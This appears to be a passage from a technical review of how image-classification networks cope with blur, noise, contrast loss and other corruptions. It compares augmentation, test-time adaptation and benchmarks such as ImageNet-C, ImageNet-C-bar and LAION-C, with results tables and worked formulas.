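Most users fine-tune a pretrained network, which means continuing its training with small weight changes. In their work on quality-resilient networks, Dodge and Karam fine-tuned VGG-16 on several small datasets, including Caltech256, a collection of photographs of common objects. Half the images in each training batch were sharp, and the rest had blur or noise of random strength. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion strength, which is roughly the average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

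| VGG-16 fine-tuned on | Score under noise | Score under blur |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Sharp and noisy images | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Sharp and blurred images | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| All three kinds | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Weighted mixture of the first three networks | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Training on blur doubled the score under blur, while training on noise left it almost unchanged. The single network trained on all the distortions did slightly worse on each one than the network trained only on that distortion. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight kinds of image mostly did not have this problem, perhaps because they were trained from scratch and for longer.

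The mixture in the last row combines the class probabilities of three networks:

p = w₁p_sharp + w₂p_noise + w₃p_blur

A small additional network predicts the three weights from the image. It has 98,500 parameters, compared with about 135 million in each VGG-16. For mild distortions the best weights are roughly equal, and for strong ones most of the weight goes to the matching specialist. The basic version needs three large networks instead of one, although Dodge and Karam also tried sharing parameters between them. The system has no specialist for low contrast or any other alteration it wasn't trained on.

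Hendrycks and Dietterich report that, in 2016 experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues, fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to generalise to other types, and fine-tuning on several could slightly reduce performance. The failure to generalise is plausible because different blurs remove different detail.

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained networks on both clear and blurred images. These networks were more robust than standard ones to several forms of visual noise, more sensitive to shape, and better at predicting the brain's responses to objects. Jang and Tong argue that standard training sets are unnaturally sharp, because much of what people see is blurred, especially at the edge of vision. Dodge and Karam found much less transfer from blur to noise. Their blur-trained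 network gained 0.03 under noise on Caltech256 and nothing on the smaller Caltech101, so the benefit seems to depend on the training procedure.

### Starting with blurred images

In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) reduced the blur in training images over time, copying how newborns' poor vision sharpens. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, they trained for one epoch with a Gaussian blur of 8 pixels, then three epochs at 4 pixels, five at 2, eleven at 1 and eighty with no new blur.

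To stop the network from forgetting what it had learned, Raj and colleagues kept applying earlier blur levels to some of the images in later stages. At each stage, the probability of each blur level is its number of epochs divided by the total epochs for all levels so far. In the last stage, 80% of the images are therefore sharp, 11% have a blur of 1 pixel, 5% of 2 pixels, 3% of 4 pixels and 1% of 8 pixels.

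The table gives error rates. The corruption figures are plain averages over the 15 corruptions, not divided by AlexNet's error.

| Network and dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, gradual sharpening | Corrupted, ordinary training | Corrupted, gradual sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 6.9% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 13.1% | 15.2% | 53.7% | 49.2% |
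| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 11.0% | 16.0% | 51.9% | 49.0% |

The method is much less useful on the larger images. For ResNet-50, it lowered the error on corrupted images by 2.8 percentage points but raised the error on clean images by 5.0. The ImageNet-100 results also come from single training runs. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced errors under most corruptions, including noise and several blurs, but increased them under contrast and brightness changes.

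It is also doubtful that the order of the images matters much, and most of the benefit probably comes from including blurred images at all. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, ordinary training gave a corruption error of 24.6%, gradual sharpening gave 17.6%, and blurring a random 20% of the images throughout training gave 18.0%. The random mixture achieved about 94% of the improvement from gradual sharpening, with a lower clean error (6.2% against 6.6%). The remaining 0.4-point difference in corruption error is smaller than the difference between the two corruption errors that Raj and colleagues report for their own method (17.6% and 18.8%).

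### AugMix: mixed alterations and consistent predictions

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed to make classifiers robust to corruptions they haven't seen in training. It makes three copies of a photograph and applies a short random sequence of simple operations to each. These include rotation, shearing, reducing the number of brightness levels, and solarising, which inverts only the pixels above a brightness threshold. AugMix leaves out operations that closely match ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as direct changes of contrast and brightness.

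The method then averages the three altered copies x₁, x₂ and x₃ with random weights that sum to 1, and blends the result with the original x:

x_mix = m x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

The number m is also random, between 0 and 1. Blending keeps the object recognisable even when one of the copies is badly distorted.

AugMix makes two such mixtures of each photograph and runs them through the network together with the original. If the three sets of class probabilities are p, p₁ and p₂, and M is their average, the penalty for disagreement is

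$$JS=\frac{1}{3}\left[KL(p\,\|\,M)+KL(p_1\,\|\,M)+KL(p_2\,\|\,M)\right],\qquad KL(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{M_c}$$

where c runs over the classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the mixtures. The average is 0.6 and the penalty is about 0.14. If all three probabilities were equal, the penalty would be zero. Training minimises the usual classification error on the original photograph plus a multiple of this penalty, so the network learns to give an altered photograph the same label as the original.

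*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 72.8 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training. AugMix also raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 76.2%, whereas gradual sharpening lowered it.

### ImageNet-C-bar and the similarity between training and test

A method can do well on ImageNet-C because it makes a network robust in general, or because its training images happen to resemble the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined these two explanations in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They represented each alteration by its effect on a network's internal features, then measured how close each test corruption was to the nearest alteration in the training set. Networks did better on corruptions that were closer to a training alteration.

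ImageNet-C-bar is a test set of ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Networks trained with recent augmentation methods were significantly less robust to these corruptions than to those in ImageNet-C, so gains on ImageNet-C may overstate how well a method handles new kinds of corruption.

The 2026 results from Yang and colleagues allow a comparison of the two test sets for newer methods. Mixup blends pairs of photographs and their labels. Suppress and Diversify, the group's own method, changes the filters in the network's first stage. During the first few epochs, it measures how much each filter's output changes when the image is altered. It then keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the rest with copies of the stable ones whose weights have been flipped or transposed. Training then continues as usual.

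| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Suppress and Diversify | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 |

In these tests, the gains from AugMix and Mixup carried over fully to the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, but most of the gain from Suppress and Diversify did not. Suppress and Diversify lowered the mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but slightly raised it on ImageNet-C-bar. A method that scores better than AugMix on the standard benchmark can therefore do worse on unfamiliar corruptions.

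### When robustness appears during training

Suppress and Diversify acts early in training because augmentation methods seem to do little to make the first layers robust. A companion study, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), measured how well a simple classifier could classify clean and corrupted images from each layer's output. AugMix and Mixup narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted performance in ResNet-50's later layers but barely changed it in the early ones.

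Yang and colleagues then followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared each layer's responses to clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the early layers, the responses were most similar near the start of training and became less similar as training continued. The later layers showed no such decline. They concluded that the early layers develop robust filters and then lose them while the network learns to fit clean photographs.

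One method tested to prevent the loss freezes the early layers after a few epochs and trains only the rest. Another saves a copy of the early layers, restores it later in training, and lets those layers change only very slowly from that point. For a ResNet-50, freezing raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and restoring the saved layers raised it to 43.1%.

The gains from freezing the early layers are good evidence that ordinary training of those layers harms robustness. It is less certain that the layers first learn something robust. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 and froze the early layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40. Robustness declined slightly with later freezing. Filters frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting values, so at least part of the benefit does not require any early learning. Random filters may help simply because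 they are not tuned to the fine detail of clean photographs.

These interventions have the same weakness on new corruptions as Suppress and Diversify. Restoring the early layers of an AugMix-trained ResNet-50 improved its mCE on ImageNet-C from 71.7 to 68.9, but worsened it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.0 to 75.1 and lowered accuracy on clean images by two points.

### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

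A trained network can also become more robust without any change to its weights. Batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations stored from clean training images. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced these with statistics computed on the corrupted test images, which requires no labels. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, a much larger improvement than AugMix achieved in the tests above.

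Low contrast shrinks the responses of all filters, while blur mainly shrinks the responses of filters that detect fine detail. Recomputing the normalisation statistics on the altered images scales the responses back to their usual range, but it cannot restore detail that the blur has removed completely.

Negatives are a different matter. As shown earlier, a first-layer filter that gives z for a patch gives W − z for its negative, where W is the sum of the filter's weights. Across many images, the mean changes from μ to W − μ and the standard deviation σ stays the same. Normalising the negative with its own statistics gives

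[(W − z) − (W − μ)]/σ = −(z − μ)/σ

Updating the normalisation statistics removes the constant W but leaves the sign reversed. It can therefore correct a general shift in brightness, but it cannot restore a light-to-dark edge that inversion has made dark-to-light.

The quality of the new statistics depends on the number of test images. A single photograph gives each filter in ResNet-50's first layer 112 × 112 = 12,544 outputs, but each filter in the last stage only 7 × 7 = 49. With so few values, the mean may say more about the object in the photograph than about the corruption. Schneider and colleagues therefore combined the stored and new statistics:

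μ = (N μ_train + n μ_test)/(N + n)

The new mean is a weighted average of the stored mean and the mean of n test images, where N sets the weight of the stored value. The variances are combined in the same way. If N is 16, one test image contributes 6% of the new mean, 16 images contribute half, and 240 contribute 94%. Even one image improved robustness somewhat, and 32 were enough to improve on the best ResNet-50 of the time, which had already been trained with strong augmentation.

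### The need for many images with the same corruption

The main objection to this method is that it assumes a supply of images that all have the same corruption. A fixed camera with a dirty lens or in steady fog provides such images, but a website that classifies one uploaded photograph at a time does not. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that standard benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications.

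A mixed batch can leave every image badly normalised. Take a filter whose responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on ordinary photographs, and 0.09 at a contrast factor of 0.3. If half the batch is ordinary and half is faded, the combined standard deviation is

√[(0.3² + 0.09²)/2] ≈ 0.22

If the normalisation statistics are computed from a batch that is half ordinary photographs and half faded versions, a response of 0.6 in an ordinary photograph becomes 2.7 and the corresponding response of 0.18 in its faded version becomes 0.8, when both should be 2.0. The stored statistics would at least have normalised the ordinary photographs correctly. An unusual mix of objects can cause similar errors, since a batch of only cats has different averages from the training set even if the images are unaltered.

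The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because a network that adapts has seen unlabelled examples of the test corruption, while one trained with AugMix has not. An mCE of 62.2 after adaptation is therefore not directly comparable with the same score from a network that classifies single images without adapting.

Later methods also change some of the network's weights during use. Tent, for example, adjusts the scale and shift in each normalisation layer to make the network's predictions more confident. Yang and colleagues compared eight such methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, in a test where the network keeps adapting as images arrive. Updating the normalisation statistics alone gave 31.5% accuracy, Tent gave 37.3%, and the best method, RMT, gave 42.2%. Starting from a network trained with Suppress and Diversify raised these figures to 31.9%, 38.3% and 44.2%. Even the best combination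 misclassified more than half of the images, although some images at this severity may also be hard for people.

### Correcting the image before classification

Another option is to repair the image instead of the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried this with local histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values within each small region of the image. In its simplest form, it replaces each pixel with the share of pixels in the region that are no brighter. In a region of four pixels, values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A contrast factor of 0.3 changes the original values to 0.41, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.59 but keeps their order, so equalisation gives the same result. It would not repair a negative, because inversion reverses the order, and it cannot restore detail lost to blur.

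This version of histogram equalisation limits how far contrast can rise, so that it does not turn faint noise into strong patterns. After five epochs of fine-tuning on equalised images, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, and its clean error fell from 23.9% to 23.6%. Error fell slightly on nearly all corruptions. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, which the standard network did not have.

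Removing noise from the images worsened performance, raising the mCE to 82.1. The denoising program was supposed to leave clean images almost unchanged, but Hendrycks and Dietterich suspect that it also removed fine detail from images without noise. If so, the harm from slightly blurring those images outweighed the gain on noisy ones. Similarly, training on noise lowers accuracy under fog and low contrast, so a fix for one corruption needs testing on the others.

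Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each image improved accuracy but did not noticeably improve robustness beyond that. Networks that process an image at several scales at once were more robust. Two such designs had mCEs of 73.3 and 73.6, although their clean error was slightly higher than ResNet-50's.

### What larger networks and current training reach

The largest improvement in the ImageNet-C paper came from using a different network. ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2 without special training or adaptation, the same score that ResNet-50 later reached with updated normalisation statistics.

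Better training has since brought ResNet-50 to about that level on single images. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for networks trained with modern recipes, which combine stronger augmentation with improved optimisation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| The same with Suppress and Diversify | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 |
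| ConvNeXt-Base, modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| The same with Suppress and Diversify | 82.9% | 50.7 | 50.1 |

The modern recipe lowered ResNet-50's mCE by about 10 points on ImageNet-C and 13 on ImageNet-C-bar, so it also helps with corruptions that ImageNet-C does not include. Switching to ConvNeXt-Base lowered both scores by a further 13 points. An mCE of 50.7 corresponds to an error rate of roughly 40% on corrupted images, compared with 17% on clean ones.

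## Later tests: LAION-C, new corruptions and real photographs

Most of the networks described so far were trained only on ImageNet. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, some of which are already blurred, faded or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how such models handle unfamiliar images, and they introduce a new test set of distortions that hardly ever occur online. They also call ImageNet-C scores saturated. The largest models do now perform very well on it, but a widely used smaller one still misclassifies about three-quarters of the most strongly corrupted images.

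### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C is named after LAION, a family of web datasets used to train many models. It contains 273 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Some of these categories are among the earlier 16, while others, such as snake, fruit and tool, are new. Li and colleagues applied six distortions at five intensities to every photograph, producing 131,040 images.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest to strongest |
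|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | tile size 4 to 28 |
| Glitched | moves rectangular regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short coloured strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
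| Luminance checkerboard | makes the cells of a grid alternately lighter and darker | by up to 50, then by 150 to 255, of 255 levels |

None of the LAION-C distortions is a blur, a uniform loss of contrast or a negative. LAION-C is relevant here mainly because it raises doubt about older results, since a web-trained model that recognises blurred photographs may have learned to do so from blurred photographs in its training data.

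### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression, but the search doesn't show how common such pictures are in the dataset or how much a model learns from them.

A numerical comparison gave the same ranking. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a network computes from them, in this case CLIP's image encoder. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, then

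$$FID=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, means of 2 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give 9 + 4 = 13. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Both figures include the difference in subject matter between web pictures and ImageNet photographs, so neither measures the distortions alone. The gap between them is more informative because both test sets were made from ImageNet photographs.

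Li and colleagues also treat difficulty as a sign of unfamiliarity. They tested 58 models, whose scores levelled off at similar values on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. This argument is the weakest of the three. Low scores are partly a result of the design, because the researchers set the strongest intensities so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Even a familiar distortion can be hard if it destroys information.

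To check that enough information remained in the distorted images, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. On the strongest mosaics it rose from 14.7% to 47.7%. The images therefore contain enough information for a network to identify most of the categories.

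That evidence doesn't have to come from the object. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, so a network may label an image "fish" because of a visible patch of water. Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably relies on cues that people would not use.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students completed 600 trials each, or 11,400 in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the earlier laboratory experiments, and then had two seconds to choose a category. Each person saw two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one.

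The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The best network varies by row, but the bottom figure comes from a single network. The best person also varies, because nobody saw all six distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
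| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

The best network is EVA, a very large vision transformer trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images. That training may help it with shapes and stickers, which also hide parts of the image. On mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, the best networks and the best people score within five points of each other.

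The large lead on shapes and stickers is harder to interpret, because a network can score higher by using the background even if it recognises the object no better than a person does. The lead on the checkerboard is better evidence of a real advantage, since no other picture covers the object. However, the strongest checkerboard setting can turn pixels pure black or white.

ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, is far behind people on every distortion. The change since 2018 is therefore large, although it was already visible in the 2021 comparison.

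Equal accuracy does not imply the same mistakes. Li and colleagues measured agreement between a model and a person with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of images on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the person 50%. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% of the images. If they agree on 60%, κ is 0.2.

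The models' agreement with people ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models reach their scores by different strategies from people. That is clear for models near 0 but less certain for those near 0.4, because agreement between two people averaged only 0.43 on the 2021 image sets. LAION-C has no comparable figure for agreement between people because only one person saw each image.

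### CLIP on ImageNet-C

The claim that ImageNet-C is saturated is based largely on the easier task with 16 categories. Li and colleagues also compared 40 models on all 1,000 classes, but they included only models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C. That selection is reasonable for comparing strong models, but the results cannot show that web-trained models in general do well.

CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet labels. One network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP chooses the class whose embedding points in the direction closest to the photograph's.

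Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, report that CLIP classified 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly, including 17.6% of those with low contrast and 24.1% of those with defocus blur. They used ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, which scores 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The corruption severity was almost certainly 5, since *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical results for the same model at that level. Both papers used the standard 1,000-class ImageNet-C.

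Accuracy under milder corruptions is hard to infer from a score at severity 5. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a CLIP model scored 55.1% under low contrast and 42.0% under defocus, both at severity 3. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested different versions of CLIP on selected concepts, at severities up to 4, and found that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across versions.

Model size also matters. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) tested a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, which scored 39.6% on average at severity 5. The table compares these models before and after applying methods that adapt them to unlabelled test images.

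| Model at severity 5 | Average | Low contrast | Defocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, tested by Huang and colleagues | 25.7% | 17.6% | 24.1% |
| The same with adapted class descriptions | 26.3% | 17.3% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B/16, tested in *From Inference to Adaptation* | 24.5% | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| The same with adapted normalisation layers | 33.4% | 33.2% | 27.7% |
| ViT-L/14, tested by Bao and colleagues | 39.6% | 35.1% | 34.6% |
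| The same with adapted normalisation layers | 47.0% | 48.9% | 39.6% |

Huang and colleagues adjust only the embeddings that represent the classes, which hardly helps under low contrast or defocus. The other two methods adjust the scale and shift in the image network's normalisation layers, as Tent does in convolutional networks. They gain 14 to 16 points under low contrast but only 4 or 5 under defocus. This fits the earlier point that normalisation can rescale weakened detail but cannot restore lost detail. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the normalisation layers.

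### Why corrupted images become harder for CLIP to separate

Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings become more alike as a corruption gets stronger, even for images of different classes. They call this variance collapse. In 76 tests on corrupted and clean versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the spread between the classes' average embeddings.

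Their explanation is that the embedding records the corruption as well as the object. In a simplified model with two classes, let M be the strength of the features that identify the class and d that of irrelevant features, such as the background. At severity s, the corruption adds a pattern of strength s²D, which all the images share, and random noise of strength s²n. Because CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, the spread between classes is

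V = M/(M + d + s²(D + n))

For example, if M = 4, d = 4, D = 6 and n = 2, the spread is 4/8 = 0.5 on clean images, 4/16 = 0.25 at s = 1 and 4/40 = 0.1 at s = 2. The features that identify the class are as strong as before but make up a smaller share of the embedding.

A smaller share alone would not change any labels, just as low contrast alone would not in an idealised network. An error also requires the added pattern or noise to favour some class descriptions over others, for instance if blurred photographs in general lie closer to "jellyfish" than to "bicycle". The high correlation does not show whether this happens, because anything that changes steadily with severity will correlate closely with accuracy.

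### The strongest vision models

*DINOv3* (2025) contains ImageNet-C scores for some of the largest pretrained vision models. DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters and learned from images without labels or captions. The test is a linear probe, in which researchers keep the pretrained network fixed and train one final layer on labelled ImageNet photographs. In the table, a lower ImageNet-C score is better. ObjectNet is a set of real photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

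| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 66.4% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 27.1 | 68.4% |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 29.5 | 69.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 78.6% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 | 69.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 71.9% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 | 54.5% |

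DINOv3's ImageNet-C score of 19.6 corresponds to an error rate on corrupted images of about 15% if the score is an mCE, or about 20% if it is a plain error rate. Both are far below the original ResNet-50's error rate of about 60% (an mCE of 76.7).

These results are not comparable with CLIP's 25.7%. The models here are mostly much larger, take larger images and have a final layer trained on ImageNet labels, and the CLIP figure covers only the strongest severity. Together, the results and the CLIP figure suggest that the best models nearly solve ImageNet-C under favourable conditions, but that not every web-trained model does.

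ImageNet-C still separates even the largest models, so "saturated" is too strong. Their clean accuracy varies by less than 5 points in the table, while their ImageNet-C scores range from 19.6 to 40.0. Web training alone does not determine how well a model handles corruption. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, has about the same clean accuracy as DINOv3 but a much worse score on corrupted images. The averages do not show how these models differ on blur and low contrast.

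There is less evidence for multimodal models that give written answers to questions about images. Li and colleagues ran 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 12,000 ImageNet-C images, again with 16 categories and only ten photographs per category. They call the result a ballpark estimate. On LAION-C, GPT-4o's errors on sticker images typically matched the contents of the stickers. None of these studies tested a model on full colour inversion, so they do not show whether web training has solved that problem.

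### Corruptions that depend on distance

The corruptions in ImageNet-C do not depend on how far away things are, so even a perfect score would not show how a model handles real blur or fog. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* describes 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or three-dimensional shape of the scene.

To imitate an out-of-focus lens, the method divides a photograph into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp, blurs the others according to their distance from it, and recombines the layers. The object may be sharp against a blurred background, or the reverse. For motion blur, the method turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves an imaginary camera through it and combines the views. Nearby objects smear more than distant ones, as in a photograph taken from a moving car.

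The fog formula is

x′ = t x + (1 − t)A,  t = exp(−βd)

where A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β sets the thickness. It can be rewritten as A + t(x − A), which is the contrast formula from the start of the report with a contrast factor that depends on distance. With β = 0.1 per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its contrast and one 20 metres away keeps 14%. A dog in the foreground might therefore remain clear in fog that hides the trees behind it.

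The researchers matched each level of a corruption such as motion blur to the same level in the original benchmark using SSIM, a measure of how similar an altered image is to the unaltered one. The corruptions can also be applied to ImageNet, which has no depth data, by using a separate network to estimate depth.

Methods such as adversarial training and training on varied image styles were not enough to protect networks against these corruptions. However, most of the experiments tested networks that estimate distance or the orientation of surfaces, so the finding may not apply equally to classifiers. The corruptions and photorealistic computer renderings exposed similar weaknesses. This is evidence that the corruptions are realistic, although renderings are not photographs.

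### Synthetic corruptions and real photographs

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models and found little or no transfer. In *The Many Faces* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues found that methods that helped with ImageNet-C's simulated blurs also helped with photographs that were blurry when taken.

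Taori and colleagues first allowed for the fact that more accurate models tend to do better on every test. They used clean accuracy to predict each model's accuracy on a new set of photographs, and counted only the difference from that prediction:

effective robustness = actual accuracy − accuracy predicted from clean images

If models with 75% clean accuracy usually score 63% on the new photographs, one of them that scores 64% has an effective robustness of 1 point. A method could make a model much more accurate on blurred images and still leave its effective robustness close to zero.

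The studies are compatible because they used different kinds of photographs. The 2020 study's test sets included ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a fresh sample collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet test images. Most of the difficulty in these sets comes from something other than blur or poor contrast, and there is no obvious reason why learning to recognise a blurred chair should help with a sharp photograph of a chair lying on its side. Hendrycks and colleagues compared simulated blur with real blur, where transfer is far more likely. Their results on other changes, such as where a photograph was taken, were much less consistent.

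The *DINOv3* results show that newer models also rank differently on corrupted images and on other difficult images. DINOv2 does better than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C but scores 12 points lower on ObjectNet. Across the nine models in the table, the rankings on the two tests have a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is a rough estimate because there are so few models, but it agrees with the finding that resistance to corruptions is a poor predictor of how well a model handles other kinds of difficulty.

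ImageNet-ES, which Eunsu Baek and colleagues introduced in 2024, alters images with a real camera. The researchers took about 202,000 photographs of existing pictures on a screen, varying the camera's settings under controlled lighting. Unlike a simulated contrast change, a bad exposure can lose detail before the camera saves any pixel values. Because the pictures were shown on a screen, the test leaves out the effects of distance that the 3D corruptions add.

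Training on variations in lighting and camera settings, as well as the usual digital alterations, improved robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. Baek and colleagues also found that better camera settings could improve accuracy substantially without a larger model. This requires control of the camera, but it can prevent a loss of detail that later processing could not reverse.
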